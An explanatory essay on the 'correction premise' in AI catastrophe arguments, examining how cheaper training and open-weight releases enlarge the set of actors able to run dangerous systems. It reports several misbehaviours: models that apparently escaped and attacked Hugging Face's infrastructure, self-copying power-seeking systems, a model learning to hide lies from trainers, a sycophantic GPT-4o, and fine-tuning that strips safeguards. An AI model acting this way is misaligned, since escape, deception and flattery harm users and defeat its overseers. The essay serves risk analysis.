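# How falling training costs and open weights enlarge the set of actors that correcting AI risk must cover

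## What is a correction premise, and whom must it cover?

Arguments that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe are often risk decompositions, in which the author splits the claim into separate premises, assigns a probability to each and multiplies the probabilities. One of these premises is usually the correction premise, which concerns whether people will detect dangerous behaviour in AI systems and stop it before the damage becomes permanent. That depends partly on how good laboratories and governments are at catching trouble. It also depends on which people and organisations can run a dangerous system, because somebody has to catch the trouble wherever one runs, and the set of those able to run one changes over time.

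A toy example shows where correction enters. The probabilities are for illustration only.

1. Within some period, somebody builds AI systems able to cause a catastrophe: 60%.
2. Given that, some of these systems behave dangerously once people put them to use: 50%.
3. Given both, society fails to detect and stop the behaviour before the damage is permanent: 20%.

Each figure assumes that the lines above it are true, so the 50% is the chance of dangerous behaviour given that someone has already built the systems. Multiplying the three figures (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2) gives a 6% chance of catastrophe. Line 3 is the correction premise, and the total is proportional to it. Raising society's chance of failing from 20% to 40% doubles the total to 12%. If society never corrects anything, the total is 30%, and if it always does, the total is zero whatever the other lines hold. The estimate therefore depends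 heavily on what line 3 means. Its wording doesn't specify how many dangerous systems there are, who runs them or how long society has to keep succeeding, so someone could put it at 20% while picturing a week-long crisis at one laboratory.

### Noticing and stopping

This sense of "correction" comes from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which makes a six-premise argument. Carlsmith considers an AI system that starts to gain or hold on to power, such as money, computers or influence over people, in ways nobody intended. People correct the system if they notice this and prevent it from getting or keeping the power it seeks. Correction can therefore fail because people don't notice the problem, or because they notice it but don't stop the system.

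In Carlsmith's easy case, a laboratory sees its AI system try to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down. The laboratory owns the machine, reads the logs and controls the off switch, all in one building. In the hard case, the system has broken into an unknown number of computers and copied itself onto them. The problem may still be easy to notice, but it is hard to stop, and Carlsmith mentions shutting down the internet as an example of what destroying every copy might require. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a recent real incident. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure, and days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out.

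Carlsmith limits his argument to systems whose own objectives have gone wrong and sets aside cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people. A correction premise for AI catastrophe in general must cover both, because people can still use an obedient system to attack a society that stops every disobedient one.

### Weights, compute and thresholds

An AI model is physically a file of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, uses the term "weights" for these numbers, which determine what output the model produces from a given input. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them against examples. A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

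Making the file is far harder than copying it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes two models the company gave away, reports that training the larger one took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, equivalent to about 240 years on a single chip. The finished file is 60.8 gibibytes, small enough for an ordinary external drive, and the model runs on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model needs as little as 16 gigabytes, which many home computers have.

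Both are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the trained weights, run them and change them. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and users send requests to the developer's or a cloud company's machines. Some open-weight models are also open source, but many are not, since developers who publish weights often keep the training code and data to themselves.

A capability threshold is a fixed level of AI ability above which a system could contribute to catastrophe. Companies set their own thresholds, and OpenAI's, called "High" capability, covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cyberattack, and AI that improves AI. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained copies to be as dangerous as it could make them in the first two areas and concluded that they still fell short of the threshold. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses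 "red lines" for outcomes to rule out altogether and "yellow lines" for early warnings. It argues that open-weight models need a different margin of safety because most controls on the use of a closed model stop working after the weights are public.

The threshold in that definition is fixed, so it stays where it is while the best models keep improving. The first actor to cross it is a leader in the field at the time, but the fiftieth may be years behind the leaders and still be as far past the threshold as they once were.

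### Three readings of "society corrects the problem"

Here, an actor is any state, company, group or person able to train, modify or run an AI system of a given capability. The phrase "society corrects the problem" can then mean at least three things.

- The first-system reading: society stops the first dangerous system.
- The leading-developer reading: the developers with the most capable models make their systems safe.
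- The all-actor reading: every actor who ever reaches the threshold either runs safe systems or runs into defences that hold.

Each of these readings is defensible. The first-system reading has some support because one correction can set off others. Carlsmith expects that a frightening failure would lead to product recalls, new laws, perhaps international agreements, and in an extreme case worldwide bans on certain automated systems. Stopping the first system would then also prevent much of the risk from later actors, but only if the new rules reached them and the repair fixed the underlying problem. In Carlsmith's example, a system penalised for lying may learn to avoid the lies that its trainers can detect. The hope described later in the same work is therefore more demanding, since it requires humanity to correct the problem "and to prevent it from re-arising".

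The leading-developer reading is practical because leading developers are few, a government can name them, and their systems can do the most damage. Much current AI safety practice also focuses on these developers. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. These documents commit a developer to certain precautions if its models reach certain thresholds. Each framework applies only to the company that wrote it, and most of the commitments are voluntary.

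The all-actor reading is the most demanding because it must hold for every actor at all times. A single new actor can make it false, even if safety techniques get no worse and every careful actor stays careful.

Suppose the threshold is the ability to break into an electricity grid's control systems without human help. In year one, a company trains the first model that can do it. During a test, the model starts probing a real network, and staff notice the same afternoon and shut it down. In year two, that company and its two closest rivals work out what went wrong, retrain their models and add monitoring, and none of their systems does anything similar again. In year four, another company, some way behind those three, publishes the weights of a model with the same ability. Two hundred organisations download it. Of these, 199 run it as supplied, but one trains the model to stop refusing harmful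 requests and uses it to break into a grid whose operator never repaired the weakness.

On the first-system reading, society corrected the problem in year one. On the leading-developer reading, it did so in year two, and the correction was still holding in year four, but the grid went down anyway. Someone who had put a low number on line 3 of the toy example because the leading developers were competent would have underestimated the risk, even though they were right about the developers.

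The correction premise could describe a one-time correction, which removes the danger for good once somebody has made it. Or it could describe a continuing all-actor requirement, under which society has to keep every capable actor safe, including those who become capable later. Which one it describes depends partly on how quickly new actors arrive and whether anyone can stop them or shield others from them. It also depends partly on how a growing number of actors changes a probability that appears only once in the decomposition.

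### Six routes to a capability

How an actor reaches the threshold also matters, because it determines whether anyone can later bring that actor back below it. There are six main routes.

| Route | What the actor ends up with | What the original developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Renting access | Answers from a model on machines that the developer or its cloud partner controls | The access |
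| Downloading weights | A working copy of an open-weight model | Nothing |
| Modifying downloaded weights | An altered copy, possibly without safeguards | Nothing |
| Theft | A working copy of a closed model | Nothing, after the copy has left |
| Distillation | A new model trained on a stronger model's outputs | Further outputs, though not the new model |
| Training from scratch | A new model | Nothing, since there is no earlier developer |

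The last column depends on who controls the machine that holds the weights. When a model is rented, the developer or a partner acting on its behalf controls that machine, and correction can be quick. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o. After an update in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Users did not have to install or agree to anything.

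They contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If the same fault had turned up there, OpenAI could only have published a better version and asked people to switch. OpenAI accepted this before the release, warning in its model card that attackers could retrain the models for harm and that the company would then be unable to add protections "or to revoke access". Even withdrawing a model within hours can come too late. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a language model, WizardLM 2, and took it down a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. 404 Media, in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, reported that several people had by then downloaded the model and put it back online. Hosting sites can delete such copies, and Bengio and colleagues think that this holds back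 many casual users with bad intentions, though not determined ones.

A widely downloaded model thus resembles Carlsmith's hard case in one respect from its first day, because there are copies of it on an unknown number of computers. But these copies did not put themselves there, they are not hiding, and most of the people who run them mean no harm. Open weights also help with one half of correction, finding the model's flaws, because many more researchers can examine it. Casper and colleagues point to the independent safety research that followed the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. However, open weights make it harder to see how people are using the model and to stop them.

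Modification makes this worse. People usually modify a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new data. Many do so for harmless reasons, such as adapting a model to a minority language or to legal drafting. But people have also fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, and that defenders can at best make the job laborious. It is not very laborious at present. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, reports that the best methods for stopping a model from relearning removed knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on common, harmless data can also wear down a model's safety training by accident, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight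 AI Risk Management Framework*, so an actor may run an unsafe system without knowing it.

An actor who steals a closed model's weights has the same freedom as one who downloads open weights, and closed models are on average more capable. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025. But they also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that closed models are secure.

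Distillation lets an actor use rented access to a model to build another model outside the developer's reach. The actor collects a stronger model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them, which costs far less than developing the same ability independently. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic is an interested party and uses this account to argue for controls on chip exports, but the account still shows that revoking access can be weaker in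 practice than it looks in the table. Even a lasting ban has no effect on the model that the other laboratory has already trained.

An actor who trains a model from scratch doesn't need another developer's model, so no one can stop them by withdrawing access. The obstacle is cost. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few actors can pay. But the cost of reaching a fixed threshold, one that another model passed years ago, falls over time.

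## How fast does training to a fixed capability get cheaper?

The cost of the most expensive AI training runs grows 3.5 times a year and their compute grows 5 times a year, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. But matching any one of those models gets cheaper once it exists. A developer who only wants the capabilities of the best model from three years ago has better methods, data and chips than its makers had, and needs far fewer operations.

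Catch-up algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a capability that some model has already reached. Algorithmic progress at the frontier is how much better the leaders' newest models become, for a given amount of compute, because methods improve. The two rates can differ a lot because a follower already knows that the capability is possible, can often read how the leader achieved it, and may be able to train on the leader's outputs. The frontier rate is also harder to measure, because it depends on what would have happened if, for example, someone in 2012 had used today's compute with 2012's methods. Measuring catch-up requires only each model's release date, its test score and an estimate of its training compute.

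The rate of catch-up determines who can follow the frontier. In the electricity-grid example, the company in year four would have found it no harder to catch up if progress at the frontier had stopped after year one.

### The rate from 2012 to 2023

Much of the later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models released between 2012 and 2023. Each evaluation measured how well a model predicted unseen text from Wikipedia or an older collection called the Penn Treebank. Researchers have used these texts for many years, so old and new models have comparable scores.

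Ho and colleagues then fitted an equation to the scores. In simplified form it is L = A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the model's prediction error, N is the number of parameters (the weights in the file), D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The equation represents progress as a yearly multiplier on N and D, so a recent model with a billion parameters performs like an older, larger one. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so reductions in parameters and text multiply. If better methods halved both the parameters and the text needed every 16 months, they would halve the compute needed every 8 months.

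The study found that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed capability halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3, and people usually round the factor to 3. In 2026, Epoch AI published a recalculation with updated data that kept the central estimate at 3 but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64.

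The study covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, which includes fine-tuning and, more recently, training models to reason at length before they answer. The first of these reasoning models appeared in September 2024, after the study's data end. The 8-month figure is therefore best read as a historical estimate, and it probably understates the total saving since then.

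### Following the record-holders

Aaron Scher used newer models and a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk. The method has four steps.

1. Choose a score on the Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used tests that the company Artificial Analysis compiled, and find every model from 2023 to 2025 that reached it.
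2. Put these models in order of release and keep only the record-holders, meaning each model that used less training compute than any earlier one at that level.
3. Plot the record-holders' compute against time on a logarithmic scale and fit a straight line. Its slope gives the yearly fall in compute for that score.
4. Do the same for other scores, five points apart, and combine the slopes.

At the median slope, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year, halving every 2.9 months. Scher also calculated an average that gave more weight to the scores with better data. That average was a 57-fold fall a year, rounded to 60 in the title, which would mean halving every two months.

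The gap between 16 and 57 comes largely from one score. At 45 points, the fitted line falls by a factor of almost 30,000 a year because it runs through six models that appeared within seven months and extrapolates their steep fall to a full year. Leaving this score out and keeping Scher's other weights lowers the average from 57 to about 25 but hardly moves the median, so the median is the better summary.

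The line for a score of 20 may be the most informative. It falls by a factor of 8.6 a year. Eight models held that record in turn between March 2023 and July 2025, making it one of the longest series in the data. It also probably starts in the right place, since OpenAI's GPT-4 was very likely the first model to score that high. GPT-4 also comes first in the data at lower scores, but weaker, cheaper models missing from the data had probably reached some of those scores earlier, which would make the later fall look too steep.

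Scher took earlier studies into account rather than accepting either headline figure at face value, and the post's overall estimate was 20-fold per year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about an eleventh as much, and did better on the tests. If the compute required falls 60-fold a year, an elevenfold reduction should take 7.1 months, so the pair fits the faster estimate well. But this is only one pair, and Scher picked it partly because both models were near the efficiency record at release.

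### Do the scores measure the same thing?

Some models are the first to reach a score because their developers used a great deal of compute with ordinary methods, which makes models that match them soon afterwards look unusually efficient. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week after xAI's Grok 3, at the same level on Scher's scale and with an estimated tenth or so of the compute, but training methods had not improved tenfold in that week. One critic argued that the whole result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was also known for heavy use of compute. Scher removed both and found efficiency gains of 44 times a year for the weighted average and 16 for the median. The critic withdrew the claim but still thought the method was unreliable because its estimates varied so widely.

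That complaint is fair, and the errors do not cancel out. The method always selects the lowest compute figure, so if a database understates one model's compute, that model can set a false record. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a rate of about 200 times a year because of a couple of wrong entries.

Developers also train their models to do well on popular tests, and test questions leak into training data. Both would make newer models look better than they are, and Scher accepted this as a limitation. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) provides some evidence that matching scores can mislead. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B equalled a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 on the overall index, but scored −42 against GPT-5's −10 on a test of factual knowledge that penalises made-up answers. An actor who needs a model for one dangerous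 task may not care about its general knowledge, but if the task depends on obscure facts, a cheap model with a matching overall score could still fail at it.

The hardest objection to settle concerns reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. They can get a good score from less training by doing more computation each time they are used, so part of the saving may be a cost that has moved from training to use. Scher replied that reasoning is an advance in method like any other, and that running a model through a harmful task usually costs little. In one study Scher cited, AI models wrote working software exploits for about $24 each. The critic thought running costs would matter more for harder tasks that models cannot yet do reliably.

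The two Qwen models offer weak evidence that cheaper training shifted some of the cost to running the model, but that this doesn't explain all of the savings. Scher estimates that running the newer model through the index produced about seven times as much text and cost about $38, compared with $3.40 for the older one. But the versions without reasoning training also scored close to each other, on a different set of tests. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the cost of running a model to reach a given score is itself falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

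By the end of the exchange, the critic still expected slower progress than Scher did but agreed that 3× a year was too low for catch-up.

### What happened to the forecast

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher also predicted that a year later, the least training compute needed to reach 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, twenty times less, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. The critic's central guess was 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or about thirteen times less.

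Looking for a score of 65 no longer works, because Artificial Analysis has since made its index harder. The same DeepSeek model scored 32.9 on the version in use in spring 2026, according to Design for Online's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp*, which reproduces the company's data, and 25.4 by July, according to LLMBase. Raschka warns in *AA Intelligence Index* that comparing scores across versions mixes changes in the tests with changes in the models. The alternative is to keep DeepSeek's model as the yardstick and look for a cheaper model that equals it on the same version of a test.

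Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B A3B, from February 2026, is a good candidate. It has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for any given piece of text, which keeps its training compute low. Artificial Analysis gives the model's spring score in its article on small models and a later score in *Qwen3.5 35B A3B vs Llama Nemotron Super 49B v1.5*. Epoch AI rates both models on its own index, in *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* and *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*.

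| Index | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Qwen3.5 35B A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, spring 2026 | 32.9 | 37 |
| Artificial Analysis, summer 2026 | 25.4 | 30 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 144 | 144 (hosted version) |

The summer row slightly overstates the Qwen model's performance, because its score dates from after a small revision in August that raised scores a little, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The model still equalled or beat the yardstick on every measure within five months.

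The amount of compute used to train Alibaba's new model is less certain. Its close predecessor, which also uses about 3 billion parameters at a time, took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP by Scher's figure. If Alibaba trained the new model on a similar amount of text, the compute needed to match DeepSeek's model fell about fivefold. If it used twice as much text, the compute needed fell about 2.4 times. Both results are inside Scher's interval but well below the central prediction. Matching that prediction would have required training the new model on roughly a quarter as much text as the old one, which seems unlikely.

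An even cheaper model may have reached the same score before the deadline, but the very smallest models did not. In May 2026 the best model with a billion parameters scored 17.9, according to Artificial Analysis, while DeepSeek's scored 32.9. In September the best open-weight model under 4 billion parameters scored 15 on a newer version of Artificial Analysis's index. The training cost probably fell at least fivefold over the year, faster than the old rate of 3 times a year. Because Alibaba's compute is uncertain, the actual fall could be only threefold, but there is no support here for a sixtyfold fall.

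### Where other estimates fall

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and a different group of co-authors, combined many tests into one scale. It first estimated how much capability rises with compute alone, using families of models that share the same methods and differ mainly in size. It then attributed the remaining improvement across all models to better methods and data. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls by a factor of 6 each year, with an interval from 2 to 50. An alternative statistical method gave 20. An appendix used almost the same procedure as Scher's and found a median of about 10, with individual results from 2 to 400. The paper calls that procedure less reliable than its main one, but Scher disagreed, pointing out that the main estimate relies on just twelve models from three generations of Meta's Llama.

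The main estimate also tries to leave out distilled models. That is reasonable for measuring how good the methods are, but less so for estimating how fast followers can catch up, since a follower who can learn from an existing model will do so.

In February 2026 Ho reviewed all of these figures for Epoch AI and gave a best guess of 10 times a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho warns that the evidence is weak and that the answer might change for arbitrary reasons. One problem is that the statistical studies treat all developers as equally skilled at any given date, which they clearly aren't. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the true rate of growth as much as nine times slower than Ho had estimated. Official and policy documents mostly quote ranges. Bengio and colleagues give 2 to 6 times a year,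 from a 2024 study, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI, gives 3 to 60.

Lower figures come mostly from small models. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, studied a public contest to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible. Every record is fully documented, which is rare in this field. Efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.6 a year with the training data held fixed, and about 2.2 with a rough allowance for better data.

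Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives another small example. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later a programmer, Andrej Karpathy, could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. The cost fell about 600-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. Byrnes attributes roughly a sixfold saving to hardware and the remaining hundredfold, or 1.9-fold a year, to better methods, better data and more efficient code. This split is guesswork, and Byrnes claims no expertise in training language models, but the two prices are hard to dispute. If the cost had fallen 16-fold every year, matching GPT-2 would now cost much less than a cent.

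Small models and large ones thus seem to give different answers.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The best explanation so far comes from Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with older and newer methods and compared the compute each needed to reach the same accuracy. The largest difference was between the LSTM, a design common until about 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it. A modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM with about 10¹⁵ FLOP of training, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times more compute. Extrapolating the two trends to 10²³ FLOP, roughly the scale of recent well-known models, gives a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000 times.

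Most of this comes from the switch to Transformers and from Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. Both help more in larger training runs. The other changes that the study tested added little, and about the same amount at every size.

Estimates that measure progress by the calendar can therefore show gains even when methods have stopped improving. Byrnes imagines that everyone switches to Transformers in 2018 and nobody improves a method again, but leading developers keep building larger models. Because a Transformer's advantage over the older design grows with size, a study of the leading models would still show algorithmic progress every year. A small laboratory with an unchanged budget would gain nothing from that progress, since it would need just as much compute to reach a given capability in 2025 as in 2018.

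The training compute of notable models grew by about 4.1 times a year, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this steady growth explains much of the apparently steady progress in methods. This could affect the estimate in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, because its preferred equation assumes that progress helps equally at every size. They also tested versions in which the benefit of size changes over time, but these fitted almost as well, so the data could not settle the matter. Scher's method is much less affected because it records how much compute developers actually used to reach a fixed score, and a larger run by a leader doesn't lower that number. Although this method is noisier, it therefore comes closer to measuring what determines who can follow the leaders.

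When a new method saves a larger share of compute on larger runs, fewer actors benefit. Suppose it saves half the compute on a $100,000 run and nine-tenths on a $100 million run. A dangerous capability that once cost $100 million then costs $10 million, which is a large change for a medium-sized company or a government. Someone with $100,000 gains much less and still cannot afford the capability.

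The figure of 20,000 is uncertain. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so it depends on extending the lines across five orders of magnitude. They also left out post-training, and the effect of better data comes from other studies. In Epoch AI's review, Ho thinks data may explain most of the recent gains. He notes that models improved in the year before the review without much growth in training compute, so larger runs cannot explain that improvement. Better data can also help a small developer who can get it. Distillation is one way to do so, but the usual compute figures for a distilled model leave out the compute someone else used to train the stronger model it learned from.

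### Chips and rents

The cost of a training run also depends on the cost of each operation. The long-run trend in that cost is slower and steadier than the trend in methods, though the gains come in bursts. Since 2023, the performance companies get per dollar spent on AI chips has risen about 49% per year after inflation, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the same run costs a third less each year. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips.

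But most small actors rent chips, and rents rose in the second half of 2026. Renting an H100, a chip from 2022, cost $2.69 an hour in early August and $3.28 a month later, according to market data reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). Buyers who could not get newer chips had turned back to the old ones. The cloud company Nebius then raised its prices by 17% to 21%, depending on the chip, from 1 October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

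GPU rental prices are volatile, and different measures of them disagree. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that customers were paying $2.74 for an H100 in mid-October, while the typical advertised price was $3.53. The B200, a newer Blackwell chip, rented for $6.75 an hour in early September and $9.52 by late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), though the two figures may not come from the same index.

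These rent increases are small compared with the changes in training efficiency. The 2.1 million H100-hours used to train OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would have cost about $5.6 million at the August rent and $6.9 million at the September rent. If better methods cut the hours to a third, which is a year's progress at the slow historical rate, the September bill would be $2.3 million.

### A $100 million run, three years later

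Suppose a developer has just spent $100 million on compute to train the first model to cross some capability threshold. The table shows what another actor would pay to reach the same threshold later if the price of compute stayed the same and only methods and data improved.

| Yearly fall in compute | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times (Ho and colleagues, 2012 to 2023) | $33 million | $11 million | $3.7 million |
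| 10 times (Epoch AI, best guess) | $10 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
| 16 times (Scher, median) | $6.3 million | $390,000 | $24,000 |

Because the yearly rate compounds, even a small change in the estimate greatly affects who can afford the same capability a few years later. The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about five after one year and about 150 after three. At three years, the capability costs as much as one or two large houses under one estimate and as much as a car under the other.

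The bottom row is the most doubtful. Many of Scher's lines cover less than a year, and a burst of improvement after one model's release may not recur the next year. The early gains may also be the easiest, because the first model to reach a new level is often inefficient. As the training run gets smaller, it also enters the range where the GPT-2 example and the speed contest both show much slower progress. A figure between the first two rows seems the most defensible over three years.

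The table also covers only the final training run. It omits salaries, failed experiments and data purchases, whose costs need not fall at the same rate. For the cheapest runs, these would probably cost more than the compute. A later developer can save on them by copying a published recipe, but still needs someone who knows how to carry it out.

Changes in the price of compute would shift these figures, but the cost of training would still fall steeply. If chips kept improving by 49% a year and rental prices fell to match, the $3.7 million in the top row would become $1.1 million. If rental prices doubled instead, it would become $7.4 million. Even if compute needs only halve each year, the low end of both Ho's and Scher's 80% intervals, the $100 million run costs $12.5 million after three years and about $100,000 after ten.

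## How soon do closed capabilities become downloadable?

Those prices matter to an actor who trains a model. Most actors never will, because sooner or later somebody publishes the weights of a model that is good enough, and they can download it. This wait, called the open-closed lag, is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from three to ten months. Much of the spread comes from which tests the researchers used and what they counted as a match.

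### Counting the months

Downloadable models trailed closed ones by an average of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Both figures use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The gap in May was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which no model had been clearly better. The number of days since that date is the lag for that day, and the published figure is the average of these daily lags. The lag therefore grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open model.

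The lag between closed and open models depends on how it is counted. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 that November. Kimi K2.6 therefore narrowly beat a closed model that was eight months old. Epoch instead counts from the release of the first model that scored higher than the open one. If that was Gemini 3 Pro, the lag was only five months.

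Epoch's main rule is even more generous. Because every score has a margin of error, Epoch re-estimated the scores many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these re-estimates. Under a stricter rule requiring the open model's central score to be higher, the average lag rises from four months to six.

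The change from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag is growing, because the earlier figure is an average over almost three years and the later one over only five months.

### Tests that developers can and cannot see

The lag can also be measured test by test. A 2026 comparison set score thresholds on 17 tests, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each threshold. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 passed them 4.3 months later. The recent lag was 4 to 6 months on the nine public tests and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones, whose questions are not openly available. By both measures, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

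The most likely explanation is that open developers train harder for the public tests, or fail to remove the questions from their training data. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a clear example in GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 91.4% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, close to the 90.9% scored by Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8. But on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Z.ai had said its model's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on that test.

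Part of this contrast arises because every leading model gets more than 90% of the science questions right, so the test can no longer separate them. That part is unrelated to training for the test.

Private tests can also make the lag look longer than it is. Testers often run Chinese open models on other companies' servers to keep their questions secret, and some of these companies run the models badly. This problem cannot explain CAISI's result, because CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check the set-up.

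CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. It based the estimate on results from 35 models on 15 tests, which it combined using a method from the study of school exams. The method gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)), so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability.

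### The lag in cyberattack

Capability thresholds concern particular dangerous abilities, and an open model can trail closed models in one of these even when its overall score is close to theirs. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's overall index, behind two closed models, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). But it scored 32% in a CAISI test on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. GPT-5.5, a closed model from April, had scored 40.7%.

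The UK's AI Security Institute has measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models.

- Narrow tasks: 70 separate problems in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption. They range from what a data analyst could manage to what takes an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each problem.
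- Simulated networks: long attacks that a model must plan and carry out alone. One has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On the 32-step attack on a simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it has few of them, and because a model may stall from poor long-range planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. The networks also have no active defenders, so the results are useful for comparing models but not for predicting how an attack on a well-guarded company would go.

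Overall, AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 was also four months behind on CAISI's separate cyber scale. GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, was 5.7 months behind in a study that rated tasks by how long they take human professionals, according to 4o4-ai's summary of the newsletter *Import AI*.

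The lag seems to have shortened for cyberattack capabilities while lengthening on general tests. Both could be true, since Chinese developers may have concentrated on coding, which is close to hacking. But each cyber estimate depends on one or two open models, so a single strong release could account for the apparent shortening in cyber.

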